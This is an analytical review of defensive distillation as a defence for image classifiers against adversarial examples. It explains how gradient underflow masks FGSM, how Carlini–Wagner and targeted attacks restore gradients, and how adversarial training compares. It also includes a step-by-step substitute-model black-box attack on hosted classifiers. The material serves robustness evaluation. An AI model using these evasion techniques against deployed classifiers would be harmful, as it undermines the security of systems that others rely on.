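"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" reports that defensive distillation reduced the gradients of the network's output with respect to its input by factors of more than $10^{30}$, and presents this as evidence of a smoother network. A small gradient at the original image means that the output changes very little for a sufficiently small step, but the network's answer can still change abruptly a short distance away, within the region an attacker may search.

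The confidence measurements in "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" also fit poorly with its argument that soft labels discourage overconfidence. The paper averages the deployed network's confidence over the CIFAR-10 test set, counting each misclassified image as zero. This average rose from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$. Since the network classified only 81.39% of images correctly at $T = 20$, its average confidence on the correctly classified images must have been about 99.6%. Confidence this high is a sign of a saturated softmax, which can produce tiny gradients without making the network robust.

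FGSM doesn't use the size of the gradient, so the smaller gradients that distillation produces shouldn't hinder it unless the computer rounds them to zero. If smaller gradients alone explained distillation's success, FGSM would be an especially revealing test.

### The FGSM test of July 2016

In the original paper, Papernot and colleagues did not test distillation against FGSM, but named it among the attacks that might still defeat the defense. They were optimistic because other researchers had found that smoothing the labels gave some resistance to FGSM. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reports that test on MNIST.

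They used the same nine-layer design, which had 99.51% clean accuracy before distillation, and set epsilon to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. FGSM succeeded against the undistilled network 88.03% of the time. They then trained distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each network with one FGSM example per test image, 10,000 in total. The success rate fell as the temperature rose, and was below 1.5% at $T = 100$.

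This looked much better than FGSM training. The FGSM-trained network of 2014 had an error rate of 17.9% at an epsilon of 0.25. Distillation appeared to leave less than a tenth as many errors under a larger perturbation, without training on the attack, though the comparison wasn't controlled because the networks differed.

Papernot and McDaniel's attack success rate is surprisingly low. Carlini and Wagner's network, distilled at the same temperature, misclassified 0.9% of clean MNIST images. Papernot and McDaniel don't say whether their success rate includes images that the network already got wrong. If it does, changing pixels by as much as 0.3 caused hardly any additional errors.

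They also tested only one epsilon, so the results don't show whether accuracy fell towards chance as epsilon approached 0.5, as it must under an effective attack. They generated every FGSM example from the distilled network's own gradients, which the defence was designed to shrink. Transferring examples from an undistilled network would have tested whether the protection depended on hiding those gradients.

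The transfer of adversarial examples between models was already a known threat. Earlier that year, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a classifier hosted by the online service MetaMind without access to the classifier's parameters or gradients. They queried it for labels, trained a substitute network on those labels and attacked the substitute. The hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. The first version of the paper suggested distillation and adversarial training as possible defences but tested neither against the attack.

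### What the evidence supported in 2016

A reader of the two distillation papers could reasonably have believed that the defence reduced clean accuracy only slightly and stopped two very different white-box attacks in their published form. The saliency-map results covered two datasets and a range of temperatures, while the FGSM result covered only MNIST at one epsilon. Distillation looked like the better defence against unmodified FGSM on MNIST.

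The evidence didn't justify the stronger conclusion that distilled networks had fewer adversarial examples near their inputs. That would follow only if the attacks were good at finding such examples on any network. Papernot and colleagues believed they were, describing existing attacks as approximately optimal for any target, and saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about distillation to adapt.

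Carlini and Wagner had already evaded defensive distillation with a modified saliency-map attack, which reached its chosen class on 96.4% of images at $T = 100$. They posted their short paper on 14 July 2016, five days before the date on the FGSM report. By May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) agreed in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could evade the original defence, and that this defence destroyed the gradients FGSM needs instead of reducing the model's error. Their revised version kept the temperature at 1 throughout and added a class for suspicious inputs. It lowered clean accuracy on MNIST from 98.41% to 97.28%, a larger loss than the original method had shown at $T = 20$.

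## Why FGSM finds no gradient in a distilled network

Distillation shrinks a network's gradients, but FGSM uses only their signs, so smaller gradients alone shouldn't stop it. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the logits, which become very large when the network is trained at a high temperature. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the softmax outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds most of the gradients to exactly zero.

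### How a high temperature enlarges the logits

A network trained at $T = 100$ can cancel the temperature by enlarging its logits. If the correct class's logit would lead the others by 8 at $T = 1$, it must lead by 800 at $T = 100$ to produce the same probabilities. The deployed softmax no longer divides the logits by 100, so it receives the full lead of 800.

Carlini and Wagner measured this growth on MNIST by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits (their L1 norm). Averaged over images, the norm was 5.8 (standard deviation 6.4) for the undistilled network and 482 (standard deviation 457) for one distilled at $T = 100$, 83 times as large. One logit can't lead another by more than the L1 norm, so the average lead is at most 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. Leads of 8 and 800 therefore occur on images where the networks are more confident than average.

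### When a small gradient becomes zero

With two classes and $T = 1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the wrong class's logit is simply that class's probability, $q_{\text{wrong}}$. For the true class it is $-q_{\text{wrong}}$. Backpropagation carries these two terms to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x J = q_{\text{wrong}}\left(\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{true}}\right)$$

If the true class leads by $m$, then $q_{\text{wrong}}$ is close to $e^{-m}$. The table follows three leads through ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

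| Lead of the true class | Exact $q_{\text{wrong}}$ | Wrong-class term as stored | True-class term as stored | Effect of FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000335 | 0.000335 | −0.000335 | Full step of epsilon |
| 40 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0 | Full step of epsilon |
| 800 | About $10^{-347}$ | 0 | 0 | None |

A lead of 40 makes the gradient about $10^{14}$ times smaller than a lead of 8 does, but FGSM still moves every pixel by the full epsilon because it uses only the gradient's sign. At a lead of 800, the exact gradient is far below the smallest positive number that a 32-bit format can hold, so the computer stores zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

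If an attack leaves every input unchanged, its success rate equals the network's clean error. This would explain why Papernot and McDaniel's FGSM success rate at $T = 100$ was so close to the clean error of a distilled network.

Rounding can also make FGSM's success rate fall smoothly as the distillation temperature $T$ rises. The largest logit's lead over the others varies between images, so the gradient rounds to zero at a different temperature for each one. As $T$ increases, more images leave FGSM with no gradient to follow, even if none of them is any farther from the nearest misclassified input.

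### Temperature, precision and code

The true-class term becomes zero at a much smaller lead $m$ than the wrong-class term does. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) explain in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that standard code computes the true class's probability as $1/(1 + e^{-m})$ and then subtracts 1. A 32-bit number near 1 can't record a change much smaller than $10^{-7}$, so once $m$ passes about 16.6, adding $e^{-m}$ to 1 leaves exactly 1, and the subtraction gives zero. The code never adds a wrong class's tiny probability to 1, so that term stays nonzero until $m$ is about 88, or about 103 on hardware that keeps "subnormal" numbers, which are smaller and less precise.

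Between the two limits, FGSM still has a gradient, but its direction is not quite right because it accounts only for changes that raise the wrong logit, not for those that lower the true one. The error in direction may be slight if the two logits vary in nearly opposite ways, since raising one then lowers the other.

These limits depend on the number format. Barron and colleagues report that the true-class term becomes zero at a lead of about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. The smallest positive 64-bit number is about $5 \times 10^{-324}$, so the wrong-class terms stay nonzero in that format up to a lead of about 745. The lead on an average distilled MNIST image is at most 482. An attacker who repeated the FGSM calculation in 64-bit arithmetic should therefore get a usable gradient for many of the images on which the 32-bit calculation returned zeros.

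The gradient also depends on how the loss is coded. Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss so that the true-class term also stays nonzero until a lead of about 88. They did this to repair training rather than to test defences, but the change would also give FGSM a more accurate direction at leads between 17 and 88. FGSM's success rate against a distilled network therefore depends on the training temperature, the number format and the software, so two careful experiments can produce different rates without either being wrong.

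### Why a targeted loss keeps its gradient

A targeted attack lowers the loss $J_t$ for a chosen class $t$ instead. If the network is almost certain of the true class, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial J_t}{\partial z_t} = q_t - 1 \approx -1, \qquad \frac{\partial J_t}{\partial z_{\text{true}}} = q_{\text{true}} - 0 \approx 1$$

and close to zero for every other class. The gradient that reaches the pixels is therefore approximately

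$$\nabla_x J_t \approx \nabla_x\left(z_{\text{true}} - z_t\right)$$

Subtracting epsilon times the sign of the targeted loss's input gradient raises the target class's logit and lowers the true class's. Rounding does not erase this gradient, because the loss's derivatives with respect to those two logits are approximately −1 and 1. The network's extreme confidence, which made the untargeted gradient round to zero, brings the derivatives closer to these values.

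In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) used these formulas to explain an earlier observation that targeted FGSM could fool distilled networks when ordinary FGSM could not. They found that as the distillation temperature grows, the derivative for the true class tends to 0 in an untargeted attack, while the derivative for the target class tends to −1 in a targeted one.

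Katzir and Elovici reduced MNIST to two randomly chosen digits so that they could plot each image as a point with its two logits as coordinates. Distillation at $T = 30$ made the logits about 15 times larger and placed the clean images close to the line on which one logit is the negative of the other. After an FGSM attack, most points stayed on the correct side of the decision boundary. The basic iterative method and the saliency-map attack also failed. Targeted FGSM, a targeted iterative attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack all moved images across the boundary. The results are given as plots without success rates, so they show that the two groups of attacks differ but not by how much.

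They conclude that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks and inherently unsuitable against targeted ones. Their own two-class experiment gives reason to doubt the first half. With $m = z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$, the untargeted gradient is $-q_{\text{wrong}}\nabla_x m$ and the targeted gradient is $q_{\text{true}}\nabla_x m$. FGSM adds epsilon times the sign of the untargeted gradient, and targeted FGSM subtracts epsilon times the sign of the targeted one. Both probabilities are positive, so in exact arithmetic the two attacks produce the same image:

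$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x m)$$

Katzir and Elovici had expected targeted and untargeted attacks to be equivalent on two classes. The difference they observed must come from rounding, and every adversarial image the targeted attack found would also have counted as a success for an untargeted attacker. With more classes, an attacker who will accept any error can target each wrong class in turn and keep any image that succeeds.

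The proof has a related gap, because it shows only that the derivative tends to zero. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so the network is protected only if the derivative is small enough for the number format to round it to zero, which Katzir and Elovici do mention. They also write that distillation makes the targeted gradient several orders of magnitude larger than in an ordinary network, but by their formula it hardly changes, since the derivative for the target is already −0.9997 at a lead of 8.

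The saliency-map attack fails even though it is targeted, which Katzir and Elovici treat as an exception. They attribute the failure to the half of the attack meant to lower the true class's probability. But the other half, meant to raise the target class's probability $q_t$, has the same problem, because the attack differentiates the probabilities themselves. The derivative of $q_t$ with respect to its own logit is $q_t(1-q_t)$, which is zero once $q_t$ has rounded to zero. The cross-entropy loss avoids this because differentiating $\log q_t$ divides by $q_t$, which cancels the factor of $q_t$ in the derivative.

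The cancellation depends on how the code computes the loss. Carlini and Wagner define fast gradient sign as a targeted attack and found that it failed on distilled networks because the gradients were almost always zero. Katzir and Elovici found that it succeeded. The results probably differ because some programs compute the softmax first and then take its logarithm. At a lead of 800, the stored $q_t$ is zero, its logarithm is infinite, and the chain rule multiplies infinity by zero. Other programs avoid the infinity by replacing $q_t$ with a small fixed minimum, but a fixed number has no gradient. Code that combines the softmax and the logarithm computes the gradient directly as $q_t - 1 = -1$.

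### Does blocking targeted attacks prevent learning?

Katzir and Elovici argue more broadly that a defender who removed the targeted gradient would also remove the network's ability to learn. The numbering of the classes is arbitrary, so a network could equally well learn a version of the task in which the target class is the right answer for this image. When a network is confidently wrong, training needs a large gradient to correct it. A targeted attack creates the same situation by changing the label, then uses the resulting gradient to change the image instead of the weights.

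A defence can't rely on the loss to hide targeted gradients, because any loss that can train the network to predict a new label also produces a gradient when an attacker supplies the label.

Training and FGSM both calculate the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Training then uses the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, while FGSM uses their derivatives with respect to the pixels, so a network can have small pixel derivatives and still learn. A defender can also leave the gradient in place, as long as following it for a distance of epsilon doesn't reach a wrong answer.

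Adversarially trained networks show that learning by gradient descent and resisting attacks are at least partly compatible. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists one with 91.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 that still classifies 65.9% of images correctly under a strong combination of attacks at an epsilon of 8/255.

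Katzir and Elovici suggest that researchers look for ways to train a network and then obstruct its ability to learn. Such a defense would have the same weakness as distillation, because an attacker could still use gradients from a second network or an attack that needs no gradients.

They also trained a single network without a teacher or soft labels, using the ordinary labels at a high temperature, and then set the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy and resistance to attack were about the same as a distilled network's. This is consistent with the view that the temperature stopped the attacks, rather than the teacher's knowledge of the classes.

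### Attacks that restore the gradient

Carlini and Wagner's first attack slightly modified the saliency-map attack. It divides the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which undoes their growth, and then differentiates the resulting probabilities. It scores each pixel by a difference instead of a product of two effects, and it changes one pixel at a time instead of searching through pairs. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* reports that this attack reached the chosen class on 96.4% of MNIST images at $T = 100$, changing an average of 36.4 pixels, or 4.7% of the image. The unmodified attack succeeded 0.45% of the time.

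Against an undistilled network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. These results suggest that the undistilled network was no easier to attack than the distilled one. The attack did better against the distilled network, but Carlini and Wagner warn against concluding that distillation made the network more vulnerable, since they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

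The original saliency-map attack comes in two forms, and distillation stops them for different reasons. The form that Papernot and colleagues used against distilled networks takes its derivatives from the softmax output, which has saturated. An older form uses the logits, which never saturate, but it gives every change in a logit equal weight. It may reject a pixel that helps the target class because the same pixel also raises another class's logit from −40 to −20, even though that class's probability stays at practically zero. The larger logits of a distilled network make these irrelevant changes larger too, so the attack can fail even though its gradients are usable.

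In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner avoided the softmax altogether. Their attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner part of $f$ is the highest other logit minus the target's logit. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ reaches its minimum as soon as the two logits are equal. With a larger $\kappa$, it reaches its minimum only when the network makes the error with more confidence. Since $f$ is a difference of logits, it has a useful gradient whether the target trails by 8 or by 800.

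They built one version for each of three measures of distance: the number of pixels changed, the total Euclidean change, and the largest change to any input value. All three found an example of the chosen class for 100% of the images they attacked on networks distilled at $T = 100$. That figure needs some care, because they counted an attack as successful however much it had to change the image. The distances are more informative. These are their averages for randomly chosen target classes:

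| Measure of change | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to one value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner describe the attacks as slightly less effective or about equal against distilled networks. This fits the MNIST results but understates the difference on CIFAR-10, where the Euclidean distance and the largest pixel change both rose by about 80%. Even so, the largest change was 0.023, below the common CIFAR-10 epsilon of 8/255, or 0.031. Distillation may have provided some real robustness on CIFAR-10, but much less than the original success rates suggested.

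The bottom row of the table is directly comparable to the FGSM test on MNIST, which used an epsilon of 0.3. On a distilled MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of only 0.18 to reach a random target and 0.25 to reach the hardest one, so the errors that FGSM failed to find were typically well within its limit.

They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But the average Euclidean distance to the misclassified images found by the new attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature, so raising the temperature made the saliency-map attack fail more often without moving misclassified images further away.

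An attacker can also fool a distilled network without using its gradients. Carlini and Wagner made examples on an undistilled MNIST network, using $\kappa$ to control how confidently that network misclassified them. Nearly all examples transferred to another undistilled network once $\kappa$ reached about 20, while transfer to a distilled network reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. Distillation therefore made transfer attacks harder but didn't prevent them.

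### The unexplained failure of FGSM with divided logits

Dividing the logits by $T$ fixed the saliency-map attack, and Carlini and Wagner recommend the same change for L-BFGS. Citing Papernot and McDaniel's 2016 report, they say that distillation still resisted FGSM after the division, and write that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon". The division should have fixed FGSM too, because it reduces a lead of 800 to 8, so the gradient is no longer zero and FGSM can use its sign.

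Part of the answer may be that Carlini and Wagner's targeted FGSM is a weak attack even with no defence present. Against their undistilled networks, it reached a random target on 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, even though they let it try every epsilon. For the hardest target, the rates were 0% and 1%. Recovering the gradient could at best return the attack to roughly this level. Carlini and Wagner give no success rate for FGSM with divided logits, so it isn't clear how far short it fell.

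Untargeted FGSM may also fail because no wrong class stands out. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data* (Yang, 2024) compared the features that a CIFAR-10 network computes for an image with the weights that represent each class. In networks trained at high temperatures, the wrong classes were all at nearly the same distance from the image's features. An untargeted attack weights each wrong class by its probability, so it normally moves the image toward the most likely wrong class. If no wrong class is much more likely than the rest, the step combines the directions toward all of them and may not reach any.

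Dividing the logits would strengthen this effect. Suppose the logits of two wrong classes trail the true one's by 400 and 410. In exact arithmetic at $T = 1$, the nearer class has about 22,000 times the weight of the other, and dividing the logits by 100 reduces that ratio to about 1.1. Yang doesn't offer this as a solution to Carlini and Wagner's puzzle, and it wouldn't apply to a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the class.

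Dividing the logits by a constant does help PGD, an iterative attack, against a different defence. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients had vanished for almost every input value. PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits, and then it gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Yu and colleagues rescale the logits before every step, using the gap between the two highest. For a network trained with a defence called neural level sets, rescaling lowered accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 79.1% to 40.1%. For most of the other CIFAR-10 networks they tested, it lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

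PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so even if its first step is a poor compromise between classes, later steps can move toward whichever class comes closest. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't correct its direction. That difference might explain the puzzle, but none of these experiments tested it directly by running FGSM and PGD with divided logits on the same distilled network.

### Extended defensive distillation

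Papernot and McDaniel responded in 2017 with a version of defensive distillation meant to avoid vanishing gradients. It keeps the two rounds of training but drops the high temperature, and the first network supplies a measure of uncertainty instead of probabilities for similar classes.

The defender runs each training image through the first network 20 times with dropout switched on, so the logits vary from run to run, and their variance $\sigma(x)$ shows how unsure the network is about the image. The second network has one extra output, an outlier class. Its training labels are

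$$k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest variance in the training set. Papernot and McDaniel set $\alpha$ to 0.9. An image with half the maximum variance then has a label of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class, while the most uncertain image has 0.1 and 0.9. They also added a term to the loss that involves the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, to deal with very small perturbations.

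The defence succeeds if the network gives an attacked image its original class or labels it an outlier. It also lowered clean accuracy on MNIST from 98.41% to 97.28%, which is 113 more errors on 10,000 test images. The network labelled fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. Increasing $\alpha$ caught more attacks, but from 1.0 upwards it also rejected more clean images.

Without the defence, the fast gradient attack caused errors on 90.8% of images, the saliency-map attack on 92.2%, and an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's on 96.0%. The new network correctly handled a large fraction of the fast gradient and saliency-map examples when the Euclidean size of the change was below 4. The third attack still succeeded over a range of settings.

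If FGSM changes all 784 pixels by epsilon, the Euclidean size of the change is 28 times epsilon, so the limit of 4 corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.14. If clipping leaves half of the pixels unchanged, it corresponds to about 0.2. Both values are below the epsilon of 0.3 in the first FGSM test, so that test lies outside the range in which the new defence worked well. Papernot and McDaniel point out that changes of Euclidean size greater than 5 begin to alter the digit itself, so one shouldn't expect a network to classify all of those images as before.

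The best evidence for the new version of defensive distillation comes from transfer attacks. Adversarial examples made on undefended networks, and on other networks with the same defence, produced error rates similar to those under white-box attack. If the defence had merely hidden its gradients, the transferred examples should have caused many more errors. However, its developers tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. They also suggested combining it with adversarial training, which would remove its main convenience, that the defender never has to generate adversarial examples.

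### High-temperature training since 2024

Xuan and colleagues later used the original idea without a teacher in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They knew that temperature could interfere with gradients, so they set it to 1 for every attack to make the gradients reflect the network's true sensitivity. But a distilled network's softmax saturates at a temperature of 1 because its enlarged logits aren't scaled down. To avoid this, the attacker needs to divide the logits by a number greater than 1.

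Yang, a co-author of that work, published more of the results in a thesis. These are the robust accuracies of a CIFAR-10 network at four training temperatures:

| Training temperature | PGD, 20 steps | Square attack | Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.45% | 19.09% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.14% |
| 30 | 91.09% | 0.83% | 1.33% |
| 100 | 94.29% | 2.95% | 0.53% |

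The Square attack uses no gradients; it tries random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified. At $T = 100$ it left only 2.95% of images correctly classified, so nearly all of the images that survived PGD had adversarial examples nearby. Athalye and colleagues list the success of a gradient-free attack over one with full gradient access as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. The jump in PGD accuracy between $T = 10$ and $T = 30$ also looks more like an effect of limited numerical precision than of the network gradually becoming smoother.

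Even the Euclidean attack depends on the scale of the logits, but in the opposite direction. It balances the size of the change to the input against a difference of logits, which Yang initially weighted at 0.01. Larger logits strengthen the attack by increasing the influence of that difference. At a training temperature of 0.1, which produces small logits, the network's accuracy was 83.18% under this attack but 0% under PGD.

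Yang attributes the networks' success to a weakness in PGD, but still presents high-temperature training as an effective defence against untargeted attacks. The thesis excludes attacks that choose their own target, such as one that always aims for the highest wrong logit. An attacker who wants any error has no reason to avoid these attacks, so the objection to defensive distillation applies fully here.

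This explanation applies less clearly to a further experiment, in which Yang combined a high temperature with PGD adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at $T = 1$ to 48.53% at $T = 100$, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.27%. Yang raised the temperature only in the loss on clean images. The loss on attacked images stayed at $T = 1$, where a low loss requires smaller logits, so the gain in robustness could be real. However, Yang reports only PGD results for these networks, and high temperatures are known to make PGD overestimate robustness.

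## Both defences tested side by side across epsilon

If distillation stops FGSM only because the gradient rounds to zero, a distilled network should fail against adversarial examples made on another network. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested distillation and FGSM training side by side on such examples over a range of epsilons.

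They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in many typefaces. For each dataset they made four versions: one with no defence, one distilled at $T = 50$, one trained on FGSM examples at an epsilon of 0.3, and one trained with their own method, gradient regularisation, which penalises large input gradients. Their FGSM training averaged the losses on clean and attacked images, as in 2014, but computed each attack from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, to prevent label leaking.

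They attacked each of the four networks with FGSM and tested all four on the resulting images. The results for each dataset form a 4×4 grid of curves showing accuracy against epsilon, with the tested network in the rows and the source of the examples in the columns. The four diagonal cells show white-box attacks, where a network is tested on examples made from its own gradients, and the other twelve show transfer attacks.

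A network's robust accuracy at a given epsilon can't be higher than the lowest curve in its row, because an attacker with white-box access can also use examples made on other networks. Averaging the curves in a row would hide this limit. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, makes this objection to DEEPSEC, a testing platform that ranked defences by their average result over many attacks. DEEPSEC also made all its examples on undefended networks, so its results cover only one column of the grid.

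Ross and Doshi-Velez published their results as curves, without a table of values, so the comparison is more reliable for rankings and for where curves cross than for exact differences. Epsilon also means something different on SVHN because they converted those images to greyscale and normalised their contrast. A step of 0.3 there is not necessarily 30% of the original brightness range.

### Distilled networks on their own examples and on others'

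On MNIST and notMNIST, examples made from the distilled network fooled none of the four networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez inspected the images and found that most were identical to the clean ones, because the gradient had underflowed to zero. The distilled network's white-box accuracy therefore stayed high at every epsilon, as did the other three networks' accuracy on the same images. An undefended network can't be robust at a large epsilon, so its high accuracy on these images shows that the attack had failed.

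Examples from the other three networks did contain perturbations, and on these, distilled networks did "no better and often worse" than undefended ones on all three datasets. A test limited to the diagonal would have made distillation look like an excellent defence on MNIST, as Papernot and McDaniel's July 2016 test did.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reached the same result in a revised version of their paper on attacking hosted classifiers, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their attacker sees only the labels that the defended network assigns. The attack works as follows:

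1. The attacker collects a small set of images, such as 150 handwritten digits, and asks the defended network to label them.
2. The attacker trains a substitute network on those labels.
3. For every image in the set, the attacker computes how the substitute's output for the assigned class changes with each pixel, and adds a copy of the image shifted by 0.1 per pixel according to the signs of those derivatives. This doubles the set and places new images where the substitute's answer is changing.
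4. The defended network labels the new images, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the cycle repeats, typically six times.
5. The attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the results to the defended network.

Direct FGSM failed against MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, but FGSM examples made on a substitute network succeeded at every temperature. "Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" explains that distillation flattens the gradients close to the training images, while the attacker's substitute is not distilled and still has the gradients FGSM needs. The substitute was trained on the distilled network's outputs, so access to those outputs was enough to find inputs that the distilled network misclassifies.

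### Why SVHN was different

On SVHN, examples made from the distilled network did fool other networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez note this exception without explaining it, but their measurements suggest a reason. Distillation made the loss gradient vanish for most images but grow so large for some others that the distilled network had the highest average gradient of the four.

One would expect large gradients on images that the distilled network already misclassifies. If it is nearly certain of a wrong class, the gradient of the loss doesn't vanish, as with the targeted loss in the previous section, and FGSM takes a full step. That step can't lower the distilled network's own accuracy, but it can fool another network that had classified the image correctly.

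Images that the network classifies correctly by a modest margin also keep their gradients. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient becomes zero when the correct class's logit leads by about 88 to 103. For a network distilled at $T = 50$, a lead of 88 corresponds to 1.76 at the training temperature, so an image loses its gradient entirely only if the odds in favour of the correct class at that temperature exceed about 6 to 1.

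SVHN images are cropped from photographs. They are often blurred or show part of a neighbouring digit, and networks misclassify more of them than MNIST images. Both kinds of image should therefore be more common in SVHN. This explanation fits the gradient measurements, but nobody has checked it by counting the images of each kind.

A later experiment suggests that results can vary even on MNIST. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, copied the main settings, with distillation at $T = 50$ and FGSM training at 0.3, but used a different convolutional network. They report that MNIST examples made from their distilled network did fool the FGSM-trained one. The change of network could explain this, since underflow depends on the size of the logits and on the software. However, their study may be less independent than it looks, because its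 figures for distillation and gradient regularisation in a test with human subjects match those of Ross and Doshi-Velez to the decimal.

### What a targeted step changed

Ross and Doshi-Velez repeated the whole grid with targeted FGSM, using the next digit up as the target (4 for a 3, 0 for a 9). The distilled networks' gradients no longer vanished. Adversarial examples generated from the distilled networks now fooled the other networks, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the rest.

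They also used stronger targeted attacks to test whether a network's mistakes were reasonable. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at attacked digits that the network had classified as the attacker's target, and named the digit they thought most plausible. The table gives the share of images for which they also chose the target.

| Network attacked | MNIST, saliency-map attack | SVHN, repeated targeted FGSM |
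|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Gradient-regularised | 16.4% | 46.3% |

When people also see the target digit, the attack has changed what the image shows, so the error hardly counts as a failure of the network. People saw the target digit in almost none of the images that fooled the distilled network. On SVHN, the distilled network did much worse by this measure than the undefended one. The study was small and didn't test FGSM training, so it can't be used to rank the two main defences.

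### FGSM training below and above its training epsilon

FGSM training worked much better against transferred examples. At epsilons up to 0.3, the value used in training, the FGSM-trained network was sometimes slightly more accurate on these examples than the gradient-regularised one. Above 0.3, it was generally less accurate.

The substitute-model experiments show how much the training epsilon matters. Papernot and colleagues trained MNIST networks on alternating batches of clean and FGSM images at one of two epsilons, then attacked each network directly and through a substitute. The last two columns show the share of attacked images that the defended network misclassified.

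| Training epsilon | Attack epsilon | Direct FGSM | FGSM from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

When the network was adversarially trained with an epsilon of 0.15, an attacker who saw only its labels did far better than one who used its gradients. Testing with the network's own gradients therefore overstated its robustness, as it did with distillation. At an attack epsilon of 0.4, the defence gave very little protection, since a comparable substitute attack on an undefended network succeeded 75.74% of the time.

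Against the model trained at epsilon 0.3, the substitute attack succeeded on only 1.31% of images at the same epsilon and 10.30% at 0.4. Direct FGSM's success rate rose from 0.91% at 0.3 to 29.56% at 0.4, where it was the stronger attack, as expected. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on small perturbations only masks the gradient, while training on larger ones blocks their substitute attack.

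They also tried a cruder version of adversarial training on a classifier hosted by Google. They could not generate adversarial examples at each training step on this service, so they added them in large, infrequent batches. The classifier had a clean error of 8.75% and misclassified every adversarial example from a substitute model trained over six rounds.

The result for a training epsilon of 0.3 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it rests on one kind of substitute. Ross and Doshi-Velez used the same training epsilon and found that their FGSM-trained network could not withstand examples generated from their gradient-regularised network. These examples fooled all four networks about equally well, and on SVHN none of the networks stayed robust.

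Ross's 2018 master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, revisits the experiment and adds the comparison needed to interpret this result. Under white-box FGSM, the gradient-regularised network lost accuracy more slowly than the undefended one but faster than the FGSM-trained one. If examples made against the gradient-regularised network hurt the FGSM-trained network as much as they hurt the gradient-regularised one, they must hurt it more than its own white-box examples do. Athalye and colleagues count that as a symptom of gradient masking. The FGSM-trained network was harder to fool than a distilled one, but its white-box curve overstated its robustness.

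### Gradient regularisation as a third defence

Gradient regularisation goes back to 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun proposed it as a way to improve accuracy on new data. It adds the squared length of the input gradient to the ordinary loss:

$$J + \lambda \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2^2$$

Papernot and colleagues chose distillation over penalties of this kind, although gradient regularisation serves the same aim more directly by including the gradients in the training objective.

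Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the gradient-regularised network gave the wrong classes small but nonzero probabilities, while the distilled network gave them probabilities of practically zero. The gradient-regularised network's untargeted and targeted gradients were also similar in size, whereas the distilled network's untargeted gradients vanished and its targeted gradients exploded.

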